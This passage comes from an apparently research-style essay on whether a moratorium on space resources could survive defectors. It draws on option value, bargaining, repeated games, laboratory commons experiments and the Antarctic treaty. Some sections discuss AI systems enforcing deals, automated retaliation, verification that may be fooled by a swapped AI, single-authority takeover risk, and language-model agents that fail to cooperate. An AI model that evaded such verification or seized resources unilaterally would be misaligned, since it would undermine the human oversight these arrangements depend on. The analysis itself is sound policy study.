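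If the stock would otherwise be divided in proportion to power, waiting only reduces C's share. C loses least if the gap narrows steadily throughout the wait. A growth advantage that shrank evenly from 0.2 to zero over ten years would leave E with about 3%.

The table also assumes that a scramble divides resources smoothly. It might instead be winner-takes-all, and Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could grab more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If the stronger claimant took everything, C would win a scramble today despite E's 20-fold advantage, because C starts with 99 times as much. E would win a scramble held after about eight years if the gap were still open. In that case, a moratorium would protect E during the years when it would lose.

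These results favour C settling the division now, while it still has 99% of the power. But they only measure what C owns, not whether its AI systems can yet use those resources for complex values.

### Disadvantages that time would not remove

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two reasons good values may lose a competition, and the difference matters for any plan to wait for the specification gap to close. The first is the gap itself, the difficulty of pointing AI at good values, which research may remove. The second is the content of those values, which may make them lose even if everyone has AI systems that do exactly what they want.

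Carlsmith gave several examples. People who refuse to lie, cheat or steal may lose to people who will. The most competitive way to run an economy might involve suffering or tyranny, which people with good values would reject and others might not even think about. People who want to protect frail biological humans have a weakness that an enemy can attack, and people who care whether their descendants share their values have to spend resources to ensure it.

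His most extreme example is a *locust-like* value system, under which a civilisation wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, needs matter for its paperclips and so doesn't want to waste any. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. A civilisation with good values and a paperclip maximiser would both rather keep the galaxy, and they could agree not to race. A locust-like civilisation would burn it to reach the next one sooner.

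A race with a locust-like group is harder to stop than most wasteful races. In an ordinary arms race, everyone would be better off with fewer weapons, so everyone has a reason to agree to limit them. A locust-like group has no such reason because it wants the growth and the weapons for their own sake. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require people to prevent such values from arising or becoming powerful, and he found the amount of control this might take frightening.

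How much to worry about locusts is debatable. Carlsmith admitted that he could pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and the competitors that actually arise may be nothing like that. He also doubted that a world of locusts would be worthless, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. On the other hand, a group that doesn't start out locust-like could become so. A company that seeks growth to serve its customers may come to value growth itself, and competition could reward that change.

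In the model, E's growth advantage of 0.2 might consist of 0.15 from the specification gap and 0.05 from the content of its values. If research closes the gap after ten years, E has 7% by then, keeps growing 0.05 a year faster than C, and overtakes C 52 years later. For C to stay ahead throughout a 10,000-year reflection, any advantage from the content of E's values would have to be smaller than 0.0005 a year. It is hard to believe anyone could confirm this in advance. A long reflection would therefore need a rule that stopped advantages from compounding on Earth as well as in space, whereas a moratorium of a few years could work despite small advantages.

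### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a standard argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it in 1974 for the preservation of wild land, as did Claude Henry. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives a simple version. A government can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Once it develops the land, it can't undo the development. At the start of the second period, it learns how much development and preservation are worth.

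Call these second-period values *D* and *P*. A government that has preserved the land can pick the larger one after learning both. A government that must decide now can only pick the one with the larger average. The difference is the *option value*:

average of max(*D*, *P*) − max(average *D*, average *P*).

The value of learning more before deciding can never be negative, because a government that learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done anyway. This value also doesn't depend on the government being risk-averse.

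For example, suppose today's AI systems could fill a star system with factories worth 70 units. People could instead reserve the star system for complex values, which would make it worth 100 if the specification gap closes and 20 if the gap stays open. At even odds, reserving it forever is worth 60 on average, so anyone who had to decide now would build the factories. But someone who waits to see whether the gap closes gets 100 if it does, and can still build the factories and get 70 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth 85 on average, which is 15 more than building now, so the option value is 15.

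Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for companies in 1994. A company that builds a factory today can't get its money back if the price of its product falls. If it waits a year to see the price, it can avoid building a factory that would lose money. Fisher proved that their formula is equivalent to the one for wild land. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait to invest until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

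Delay has this value only if people learn something from it. There is nothing to gain by waiting if the ignorance can't be resolved, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis. A moratorium would therefore be pointless if nobody worked on how to specify human values during it, even if the decision at the end were irreversible.

Few people have measured option value outside finance, and their results differ. According to the OECD chapter, a study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. These results can't be used to estimate the option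 value of a galaxy, but they suggest that it could be decisive or fairly minor, depending on how much people would learn by waiting.

Waiting can also let a problem get worse. The OECD chapter gives the example of a government that delays spending on climate change. The government may learn whether the spending is necessary, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. In a moratorium on space, the equivalent problem is E's growth on Earth. Suppose C can divide the stock in proportion to power either now or later, and waiting raises the value of each star system from 70 to 85. C can then lose up to about 18% of its share without being worse off for waiting. In the two-group model it loses 6% in ten years, so a ten-year wait is worthwhile. After about 15 and a half years, the loss outweighs the gain from waiting.

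The standard argument also assumes that nobody else can take the opportunity while its owner waits. A company can leave ore in the ground if it holds the mining licence, but otherwise a rival may dig it up. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled companies that compete for the same opportunities and found that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting. Companies that would otherwise wait for large profits invest when they expect to do little better than break even. In the star system example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance that a rival takes the system exceeds 18%. A moratorium is meant to let everyone wait safely, as the company with the licence can, and its option value depends on how far they trust each other to keep to it.

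### Bargains that people have to make early

The best economic case against waiting is that learning can destroy opportunities to make a deal. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that people who dislike risk and only trade what they already have would pay someone who knew the future not to reveal it until they had traded. If they also have investments to make, the news would help them choose, and they have to weigh that benefit against the lost insurance. Gaballo and Ordonez, in *The Two Faces of Information*, modeled both effects together and identified conditions under which even free, accurate public information does more harm than good.

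Fin Moorhouse applies this reasoning to the resources of space in Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements. In his example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will be left with 1. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning.

Moorhouse assumes that each country's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, so each tenfold increase is worth as much as the last. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, so an even chance of ending up with either amount is worth two, the same as having 100 units for certain. If the two countries agree to split everything equally, each gets 5,000 units, which is 50 times as much.

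Each country would accept anything above 100 units, so a deal needs only 200 of the 10,000 to satisfy both. The countries can divide the surplus of 9,800 however they like. This surplus shrinks as one country becomes the favourite, as the table shows.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
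| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The favourite demands more as it grows confident, and the underdog has less to give up in return. Both countries would accept an even split until the favourite's chance of winning reaches about 92%. At 99%, the favourite insists on at least 91% of everything, and the underdog would settle for almost nothing.

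A country that is behind has reason to settle now rather than wait for better odds, because news is as likely to hurt as to help, and bad news reduces the surplus by more than good news increases it. Suppose the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 6,016, and an intelligence report is equally likely to move that chance to 80% or to 100%. The surplus would become about 8,400 or zero, an average of 4,200. The favourite may still want to hold out, because it expects a stronger position later. The underdog can offer the favourite a larger share of today's surplus to sign now, and both will be better off than if they had waited.

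The result depends heavily on how the parties value resources. A group that wants as much territory as possible, and values twice as much territory twice as highly, would value an even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 at about 5,000. Two such groups would gain nothing from splitting the territory in advance. If one of them faced a group with logarithmic preferences, a split would still produce a surplus of about 4,900 units, but the territorial group would accept nothing less than half, while the other would give up as much as 99% to avoid the gamble. Groups with easily specified goals often value resources the way the territorial group does. E may therefore be a much tougher negotiator than either country in Moorhouse's example, and C's eagerness to avoid risk would make it easy to exploit.

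The value of a deal also depends on each group's odds of winning in the end, which can differ greatly from its present share of resources. In the two-group model, C starts with 99% of resources, but E is the favourite if the growth gap is likely to last for 30 years. C might mistake its 99% share for a 99% chance of winning and see little need for a deal. It would do best to recognise E's advantage and negotiate before E recognises it too.

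Waiting can also prevent moral bargains. Moorhouse imagines Ava and Ben, who each have 50 units of resources whatever happens. There is a 10% chance that reflection will vindicate a theory on which resources can do 100 times as much good. Ava cares about this and Ben doesn't. Ben promises Ava all of his units if the theory turns out to be correct, and Ava promises Ben 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Once they knew the answer, whichever of them had to give up units would refuse the deal, so a long reflection that settled moral questions before anyone could trade would make such bargains impossible.

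Moorhouse recognises that people may decide, on reflection, that an early deal was a mistake. He is most enthusiastic about deals between great powers to share resources, although he thinks they would be the hardest to achieve. Such deals would leave more than one group in charge of the future, which is safer for anyone who doubts that a single power would have the right values.

### Fixing shares early and leaving uses open

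The early-bargain argument and the option-value argument concern different kinds of ignorance. Countries gain by making a deal before they know who will win, and also by waiting to learn what the resources are good for. They can do both by deciding now who will own the resources and later how to use them. Moorhouse suggests something close to this, noting that early deals could cover only ownership and not plans for use.

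The two countries that split 10,000 units evenly are each sure of 5,000 and no longer risk losing almost everything. If each then waits to learn whether its AI systems can pursue complex values, it also keeps the option value, which in the earlier example raised the value of each star system from 70 to 85, or about a fifth. Waiting without a deal would bring the same knowledge, but it would also reveal which country was winning.

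In the two-group model, fixing shares would stop E from turning its growth on Earth into a larger part of the stock. But E is unlikely to accept 1%. If both groups expected the stock to be divided in proportion to power after 20 years, E could expect 36% and would demand about that much today. An early deal would protect C from doing even worse than expected, but it would not remove an advantage for E that both groups could foresee. To remove that advantage, C would have to insist on a rule such as equal shares per person while it still had the power to do so.

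Leaving uses open also helps C, which doesn't yet know how to use its share well, but it only hurts E, which already knows what it wants to do. C could compensate E by giving it a somewhat larger share or by letting it start using its own share immediately. Starting early is dangerous within the solar system, but safer in distant star systems if they are easy to defend.

Ava and Ben's bargain fits this arrangement less well because the bargain requires shares to change hands after people have reflected. A cap on early deals, such as the 10% that Moorhouse suggests, would still allow some of these bets.

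In an online discussion of Moorhouse's paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one participant proposed that instead of dividing resources, the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligent AI aligned with what is good. This would leave no shares to fight over, but the two countries would have to specify complex values at the outset, whereas the wait is meant to give people time to learn them first. Another participant replied that if the countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. Such an agreement would delay the source of E's advantage along with the claims, so E would have less chance to outgrow C during the wait, but it would also give E much more to gain by cheating.

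## Whether a moratorium can survive defectors: game theory and experiments

A moratorium on space resources could make every party better off and still collapse, because each party might do even better by taking resources while the others wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two powers, A and B, have agreed not to mine asteroids. Each year, each power either keeps the agreement or secretly mines. The table gives illustrative values for the possible outcomes in a year, with A's value first.

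| | B waits | B mines |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A mines** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by mining and 3 by waiting. If B mines, A gets 1 by mining and nothing by waiting. A does better by mining, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both mine and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by waiting.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

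Playing the game every year changes this, because B can retaliate. Suppose each power waits until it catches the other mining, then mines every year after that. The yearly payoffs are *T* = 5 for mining while the other waits, *R* = 3 for mutual restraint and *P* = 1 for mutual mining. A values a benefit next year at *δ* times the same benefit now, and *q* is the chance that B catches A in a year when A cheats.

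By cheating once, A gains *T* − *R* this year. If B catches it, A loses *R* − *P* in every later year, and the present value of that loss is (*R* − *P*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). A therefore keeps the agreement if

*q* (*R* − *P*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* − *R*.

The condition is the same if A plans to cheat every year until B notices. With the numbers in the table and a *δ* of 0.9, A will wait as long as B has at least an 11% chance of catching it each year. With a *δ* of 0.5, A will wait only if B is certain to catch it. A government that expects to lose the next election may act like the impatient player, since its successor will suffer the retaliation.

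MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought applies this reasoning to an agreement to slow an intelligence explosion. Given how well the United States and China can spy on each other, he expects that if one sped up, the other would find out fairly soon, which makes cooperation much easier. One country could begin by pledging to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keeping its word, and the other could follow. But he thinks a country would be strongly tempted to cheat if progress became so fast that it could overtake its rival before the rival found out.

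The threat of retaliation also works badly if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year of a 20-year moratorium, neither power has any later cooperation to lose, so both mine. They then have no future cooperation to protect in year 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Elinor Ostrom (2009), a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources, describes two more hopeful theoretical results for games with an uncertain number of rounds. In one, even selfish players cooperate early on if they think some others may not be purely selfish. A moratorium that ends when some condition is met therefore has an advantage over one with a fixed end date, as long as nobody can predict exactly when the condition will be met.

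### Why one decisive grab breaks the logic

All this assumes that B is still able to retaliate. Let *d* be the chance that a year of cheating gives A a decisive strategic advantage, after which B can do nothing, and let *W* be the yearly value to A of dominating. A now keeps the agreement if

(*T* − *R*) + *d* (*W* − *R*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≤ (1 − *d*) *q* (*R* − *P*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

If A is very patient, the single year's gain hardly matters and the condition reduces to

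*d* (*W* − *R*) ≤ (1 − *d*) *q* (*R* − *P*).

In the ordinary repeated game, a patient power is the safest partner because it cares so much about future retaliation. But it cares just as much about permanent dominance, so more patience doesn't make it more trustworthy when one grab can be decisive. If *W* is 10 and B always catches a failed attempt, A will wait only if its chance of success is below about 22%. If *W* is 100, the limit is about 2%.

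Better detection helps only if inspectors find A's machines while somebody can still stop them. A swarm of solar collectors might leave only a few years for this, so an inspection system that would be excellent for an ordinary arms treaty could fail here.

### Defectors who want restraint and defectors who don't

How tempting dominance is depends on what a power wants. In Moorhouse's example, two countries can split 10,000 units of resources equally or race for all of them. For a government that values each tenfold increase equally, half the resources score 3.7, all of them score 4, and a race with even odds scores 2. Compared with the equal split, dominance would add only 0.3, while racing would lower the score by 1.7. A group that values territory in proportion to its size would gain 5,000 units by dominating, and it values an even race about as highly as the split.

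The table applies the condition for very patient players to both, assuming rivals always detect a failed grab and respond by racing at even odds.

| Possible defector | Gain from dominating | Loss from a race | Waits if a grab's chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that values each tenfold increase equally | 0.3 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Territorial group, if a race wastes 20% of resources | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
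| Territorial group, if a race wastes nothing | 5,000 | About 0 | About 0% |

The government mainly needs reassurance that its rival will keep the agreement. Waiting scores 3.7 if the rival does and zero if the rival takes everything, while starting a race immediately scores 2. The government should therefore wait if it is at least 54% confident that the rival will comply. Inspections could provide that confidence without threats.

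The territorial group was never afraid, so reassurance won't make it cooperate, but the government could offer it a larger share. If the group got 6,000 units under the agreement, it would wait as long as a grab's chance of success was below 20%. The government would lose little, since its 4,000 units would still score 3.6. But if territorial groups get larger shares, everyone has a reason to pose as one. And no offer of resources or threat of a race would restrain a group with locust-like values, so others would have to stop it by force or keep it from becoming powerful.

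### How a race could burn up the prize

A race might waste far more than 20%. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled settlers who spread from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. They land, grow, and use what they have built to launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights ahead of the frontier, so each oasis goes to whoever lands first.

Suppose settlers launch *N* seeds from each oasis, and one in *A* survives the journey. Each colony then founds *N*/*A* new ones on average. If this number were above 1 at the leading edge, some settlers could accept fewer descendants in exchange for more speed, by leaving earlier or building faster seeds. They would become the new leading edge without dying out. This can continue until *N*/*A* falls to 1. At that point settlers may launch a million seeds from an oasis, but on average only one founds another colony,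 and the rest of the effort goes into staying in front.

Much of it goes into making seeds tougher. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far through the hazards of space. Settlers who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences use whatever they have to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because settlers who stop to enjoy a star drop out of the frontier population.

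The model makes the strong assumptions that technology doesn't change, that settlers vary in what they value, that the first to land keeps the oasis, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to dominate. Hanson said that whether colonies could establish property rights or coordinate in other ways needed further study. Sandberg points out that the hops in Hanson's model are short, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that fly directly to distant galaxies would pass through few generations and need only limited resources, though he allows that competition among the settlers might change their strategies.

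Hanson (2008) argued that the mix of behaviours at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. This favours making rules before settlement begins, because afterwards the people at the frontier will be the ones who paid least attention to rules. In two versions of the 1998 model, settlers do best to launch nothing until growth at home slows. This suggests that a cheat serious about racing would spend its early years building in the solar system, where others could still see and reach it.

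### Four ways to enforce a deal

In a March 2026 Forethought paper, Moorhouse considers how the United States and China could hold each other to a division of future resources without a higher authority. His proposals would also suit a moratorium.

The two countries could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither ever comes close to dominating, and answer small violations with small retaliation. This keeps *d* near zero and restores the ordinary repeated game. It works only if both countries are patient, can see each other's capabilities and are safe from any single decisive violation. They might even have to keep themselves vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. Moorhouse worries that a country could build the crucial technology in secret. The specification gap also makes agreement harder, because if one side's easily specified goals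 would let it grow by 35% a year and the other side can manage only 10%, the faster side has to give up most of its growth. The limit also has to cover factories and AI systems on Earth, so it is far more demanding than a ban on mining asteroids.

A more modest deal would proceed in stages, first covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. Governments might find this easier to sign because they can't predict how their own aims will change, especially if their leaders rely on AI advice they don't fully understand. But as with any fixed-term agreement, both sides may race for bargaining power before it expires.

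AI systems could also make threats more credible. If A has already won, B gains nothing by retaliating, so A may not believe that B would. B could solve this by handing the decision to an AI system that retaliates anyway. This resembles Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had been destroyed, but an AI could match its response to the size of the violation. A country could also bind itself by giving an AI the power to damage the country's own assets if its leaders broke the deal. Each side would have to verify what the other's AI would do, which is difficult because an inspector may approve one system while a different one controls the weapons.

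False alarms are dangerous too. If a system retaliates permanently and has a 1% chance each year of reacting to a violation that never happened, the agreement has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting through a 10,000-year reflection, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 14,000. Limited responses would make single errors less damaging, but two automated systems could still escalate by retaliating against each other's errors.

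The two countries could also jointly build an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to enforce the deal. Human forces of this kind have never been feasible, because anyone who captured one would rule the world. Moorhouse thinks an AI enforcer's motivations could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That seems optimistic while the specification gap remains. Finally, the countries could merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that breaking the deal would hurt both. Merging raises *R* − *P*, but European integration took decades.

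Moorhouse ends up fairly unsure but more hopeful than not. The methods could reinforce each other, but he warns that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

### An enforcer that nobody can overrule

An enforcer strong enough to stop every great power would be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent AI, or even a set of shared norms with effective enforcement. A singleton solves the defection problem because it can stop any grab from succeeding. If it existed before settlers left the solar system, it could also prevent Hanson's wildfire.

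But nobody could correct a singleton that had bad values or made a serious mistake. MacAskill warns in a 2025 essay for Forethought that relying on one leading country or one AI project could produce a single extremely powerful entity and lead to autocracy. He prefers plans that divide power, such as a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a leading country whose AI capabilities are spread across several companies. Dividing power makes abuse less likely but leaves more actors who might defect.

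The enforcer would also need to know when to stop. A ban on asteroid mining is simple to specify, but a ban that lasts until AI systems can pursue complex values requires a judgement about those values. If people leave this judgement to the enforcer, its understanding of their values will determine when the moratorium ends, and perhaps whether it ends. If people keep the judgement for themselves, they will compete for control of the enforcer's instructions. A fixed end date avoids both problems, but AI systems may still be unable to pursue complex values by then.

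A right to switch the enforcer off would help, but states would have to settle how many of them must agree to use it. If any one state can do it, a defector can too, and if every state has to agree, a single state that benefits from the enforcer's mistakes can keep it running. Requiring a large majority may be a reasonable compromise, although states would have to believe that a powerful AI would obey the vote.

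### Laboratory tests with later groups

Experiments show that many people are less selfish than the calculating players in the theory, but that a few selfish people can be enough to ruin a shared resource. Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game for *Cooperating with the future* (2014) in which one group's restraint benefits only later groups. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five people; otherwise, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

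About 68% of players cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer. Even so, of the 18 pools that continued to a second group, only 4 were still full for that group, and none was full for the fourth group.

The researchers then let each group vote. Everyone proposed an amount, and each player received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end. To see why voting helped, suppose cooperators take exactly 10 units and defectors take 20. Without voting, the pool survives only if all five players cooperate, which happens about 15% of the time if each has a 68% chance of cooperating. Under the median rule, three cooperators are enough, so the same people would succeed about 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people who would cooperate only if others did. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, which raises the expected success rate to almost 99%.

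The same arithmetic is discouraging for a moratorium without an enforcer. If 20 countries and companies can each break it, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all 20 keep it is only 36%.

Voting rarely preserved the pool when it bound only some of the players. In this version of the experiment, three players had to follow the median of their own votes, while the other two could take as much as they liked. In a simulation of 10,000 pools based on the players' choices, 84% survived 15 successive groups when the vote bound everyone, but 1.5% did when it bound only three players. Hauser and colleagues compared the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

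In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested peer punishment, which needs no central authority. Each group had three players with €10 each, and the game continued to the next group only if they gave up at least €15 in total. Without punishment, 5 of 17 first groups succeeded, 2 games reached a third group, and none reached a fourth. In other sessions, players could pay to reduce the earnings of group members by up to €6 each. With punishment available, 10 of 18 first groups succeeded, 5 games reached a third group, and 3 reached a fourth. Peer punishment helped a good deal, but most games still ended early.

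### Uncertain limits

In these games, players knew exactly how much they could safely take. Nobody knows how much mining in space would give one actor a decisive lead, and this kind of uncertainty can weaken cooperation. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested its effect in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), where groups of ten had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated catastrophe. Most groups succeeded when players knew the required amount. When they knew only a range, they promised and contributed too little, and catastrophe was nearly certain. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference. In a 2014 follow-up, cooperation recovered only when the range became narrow.

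Binding votes seem to reduce this problem. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran the five-player game online with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, and others knew only that it was between 30 and 50. The table shows how often groups left the pool intact.

| | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
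|---|---|---|
| No vote | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Binding median vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Uncertainty had no clear effect here, perhaps because groups that couldn't vote did so badly anyway. But when Balmford and colleagues randomly recombined the players' decisions into many simulated groups, uncertainty lowered the success rate from 19% to 8% without voting and from 90% to 78% with voting.

This is a reason for a moratorium to use a bright line such as "no mining at all", even if some mining would be safe. If the rule banned only "destabilising" amounts of mining, each party would be tempted to assume that its own amount was fine.

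### Agreements, sanctions and who benefits

Earlier research tested whether people need an outside enforcer to cooperate. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared three arrangements for players who shared a resource. Some could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. Others could punish each other repeatedly but not talk. A third set talked once and could then punish each other. A single conversation helped only for a while, whereas repeated conversations kept cooperation high. Punishment without talk brought little benefit after subtracting what players paid for it. Groups that discussed and chose their own system of sanctions did best.

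Later work casts doubt on the value of sanctions. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, punishment by other players improved neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, even when players could also make informal agreements. The agreements were much more effective. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but finds little support for it in ethnographic and historical evidence. Institutions that arise spontaneously tend to use methods that demand little of the people using them, and to turn short encounters into open-ended relationships. On this evidence, a permanent forum where space powers meet often might do more for a moratorium than harsh penalties.

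How much people restrain themselves also depends on who benefits. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some players had a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. These players cooperated more, except when the researchers played recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. A shared endowment would give people a similar stake by guaranteeing them part of whatever they left alone.

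National rivalry makes restraint less likely. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 people, in which players chose more selfishly when the benefits of restraint would go to members of another group. The groups in the second experiment were Japanese and Chinese. A moratorium that citizens see as saving the asteroids for a rival country will probably be harder to maintain than one that guarantees them a share.

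### AI agents that share a resource

AI systems may one day run the mining machines, so it matters how they behave in games like these. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents share a simulated fishing lake, pasture or river for up to 12 months. The agents chose how much to use and could then discuss it. The resource replenished itself from what they left, but collapsed if they left too little. Most models failed, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication helped, as did prompts to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

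Those models were much weaker than today's, and some of their failures came from not working out the long-term effects of their choices. Better reasoning should fix those failures, but it won't necessarily make agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents contribute to a common fund and choose between groups with and without sanctions. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, struggled to cooperate, while some conventional models cooperated consistently. This fits the theory, since an agent that works out the one-shot prisoner's dilemma correctly will defect. But the result is weak evidence about how a mining company's AI would behave, because that AI would presumably follow its owner's instructions about whether to respect a treaty.

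### From small groups to states and AI developers

States may in some ways be better placed to cooperate than the players in these experiments. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other's facilities, and link a space agreement to trade or security. Players in Hauser and colleagues' game couldn't communicate, and later groups couldn't reward or punish earlier ones. States that keep a moratorium would usually still exist to benefit from the results.

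In other ways the games make restraint too easy. The experimenters' software enforced the votes, so players who lost could not disobey. Two great powers can both ignore a vote on a moratorium, so the version with a partly binding vote is the closer comparison. The players were also ordinary people who could earn perhaps a dollar or a few euros. Countries and AI companies tend to choose leaders who are good at competing, and these leaders answer to voters or shareholders who may punish restraint.

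The largest difference is that players in these games could not use what they took to become stronger. A defector in Hauser and colleagues' game could take at most 20 units and then had to leave. A company that breaks a moratorium keeps its mines, builds more machines with the metal, and is harder to stop the following year.

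## How past treaties have held resources open

Governments have already agreed to leave three areas unowned: Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space. Rival states signed these agreements and have had decades to break them, so they are better evidence of how states behave than laboratory games are. In each case it matters what the parties froze, whether the most capable countries agreed, who checks compliance, and what happened once someone wanted the resources.

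### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which allows only peaceful uses of the continent. Article IV sets the claims aside without settling them.

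Countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty neither gave up their own claims nor recognised anyone else's. Article IV also rules out new or larger claims while the treaty is in force (United Nations, 1961). States normally strengthen their title to land by occupying and governing it, which gives rivals a reason to hurry. But nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a claim, so building more bases there would not strengthen its title.

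Countries still gain something by going to Antarctica. Apart from the original twelve signatories, only countries that do substantial research there get a vote on how to run it, and they have usually qualified by building a station. But competing for a vote is much less dangerous than competing for land. Decisions need consensus, so a new voter can block the others but can't take anything from them.

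Compliance with the Antarctic Treaty is easy to check. Any country with a vote under the treaty can send observers to inspect any station at any time without asking permission, and the stations are few and hard to hide. The treaty stayed in force when Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, even though the two countries claimed some of the same Antarctic territory.

The Antarctic Treaty didn't cover minerals. In 1977, after oil prices had soared, the parties urged everyone not to explore for minerals or mine them while governments negotiated rules. This was a moratorium on claims that would end once the parties agreed on the rules. They finished the rules in 1988. The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* would have permitted mining under tight regulation, on terms meant to suit both the countries with territorial claims and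 those that recognised none.

The mining convention could take effect only if every country with a claim in Antarctica joined, and in 1989 Australia and France refused. They pushed instead for a full system of environmental protection and got it two years later, as the Australian Antarctic Program recounts in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Article 7 of the 1991 *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. This ban replaced a moratorium that was meant to last until there were rules for mining.

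This ban continues indefinitely unless the parties change it, as the Australian Antarctic Program explains in *The Madrid Protocol*, although many people believe it expires in 2048. Until then, any change needs the unanimous agreement of the countries with votes, according to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). After 2048, any of these countries can call a review conference. A majority of all the parties could then vote to lift the ban, provided that it included three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991. But the change would take effect only if all 26 ratified it and binding rules on mining were already in force, so any one of them could keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify.

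Any party may leave the Protocol on two years' notice if a review conference approves a change and that change hasn't taken effect three years later. A country that wanted to mine would first have to persuade most of the others to approve a change, and even then it could not leave this way before 2053.

It is hard to tell how much the ban on Antarctic mining has restrained anyone, because ice covers nearly the whole continent and no company has shown that it could mine there at a profit. Fleets could already sell krill and fish, so the same governments agreed in a 1980 convention to a system of catch limits rather than a ban on fishing.

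The exception for science is also a weak point. Russia describes its seismic surveys off Antarctica as research, but the geographer Klaus Dodds warned British members of parliament in 2024 that the surveys might be prospecting. Inspectors who see a survey ship can't tell what its owner plans to do with the data.

### The deep seabed

Potato-sized rocks containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, mainly in a part of the Pacific called the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should be the common heritage of humankind.

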